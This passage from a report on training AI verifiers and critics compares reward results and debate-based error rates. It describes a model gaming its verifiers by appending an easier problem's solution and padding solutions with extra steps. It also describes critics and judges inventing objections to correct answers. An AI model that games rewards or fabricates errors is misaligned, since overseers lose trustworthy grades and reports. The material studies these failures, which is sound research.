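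The researchers also used each of the two vote-trained verifiers to reward a model learning to solve math problems. The verifier that gave explanations scored lower on ProcessBench, 65.7 against 67.5, but the model trained with it solved 47.4% of problems on average, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the other verifier. This is close to the test that OpenAI wanted for CriticGPT but found too expensive. The result suggests that the critic with the better location score doesn't always train the better model, although a gap of about three points between two training runs could be partly luck.

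The model being trained also learned to exploit the verifiers. In early runs, it attempted the assigned problem and then added the solution to a different, easier one. The verifier graded the added solution and gave full marks, while accuracy on separate tests fell almost to zero. Rules about the answer's format prevented this. When Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the share of correct steps, the model split simple calculations into many small steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

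### Invented objections in debates

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured how often critics objected to correct answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Objections to correct answers made up 0.8% to 1.7% of all cases on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. The table converts these figures into separate rates for correct and wrong answers.

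| Critic | Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16% | 37% |

The critics missed flaws much more often than they rejected correct answers. The two puzzle figures for wrongly rejected answers represent only one and two cases, so they don't show which of those critics makes this mistake less often.

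The study calls an objection fabricated only when the critic rejects a correct answer. It counts rejecting a wrong answer for an invented reason as a correct rejection, so the true number of invented objections could be higher. DeepSeek's original reward had the same weakness.

Some objections came from misreading the work. On one puzzle, a critic worked out the right answer but misread a 6 in the proposed grid as a 7, and it kept objecting after the other model quoted the row again. Judges also invented errors. In one programming case, both debaters correctly accepted a program, but the judge rejected it because it thought a line would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just before it prevented that. The judge had been instructed to construct its own counterexample, which may have encouraged this. A second check can therefore add false objections as well as remove them.

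The researchers didn't train any critics on debate results, but they found a way such training could go wrong. They reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests, and flagged problems in 646 of them. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. January 1 to 10 should give ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic rewarded for predicting test results would learn to object to the correct program, and under the repair rule it would earn credit for getting someone to change the output from ten entries to nine.
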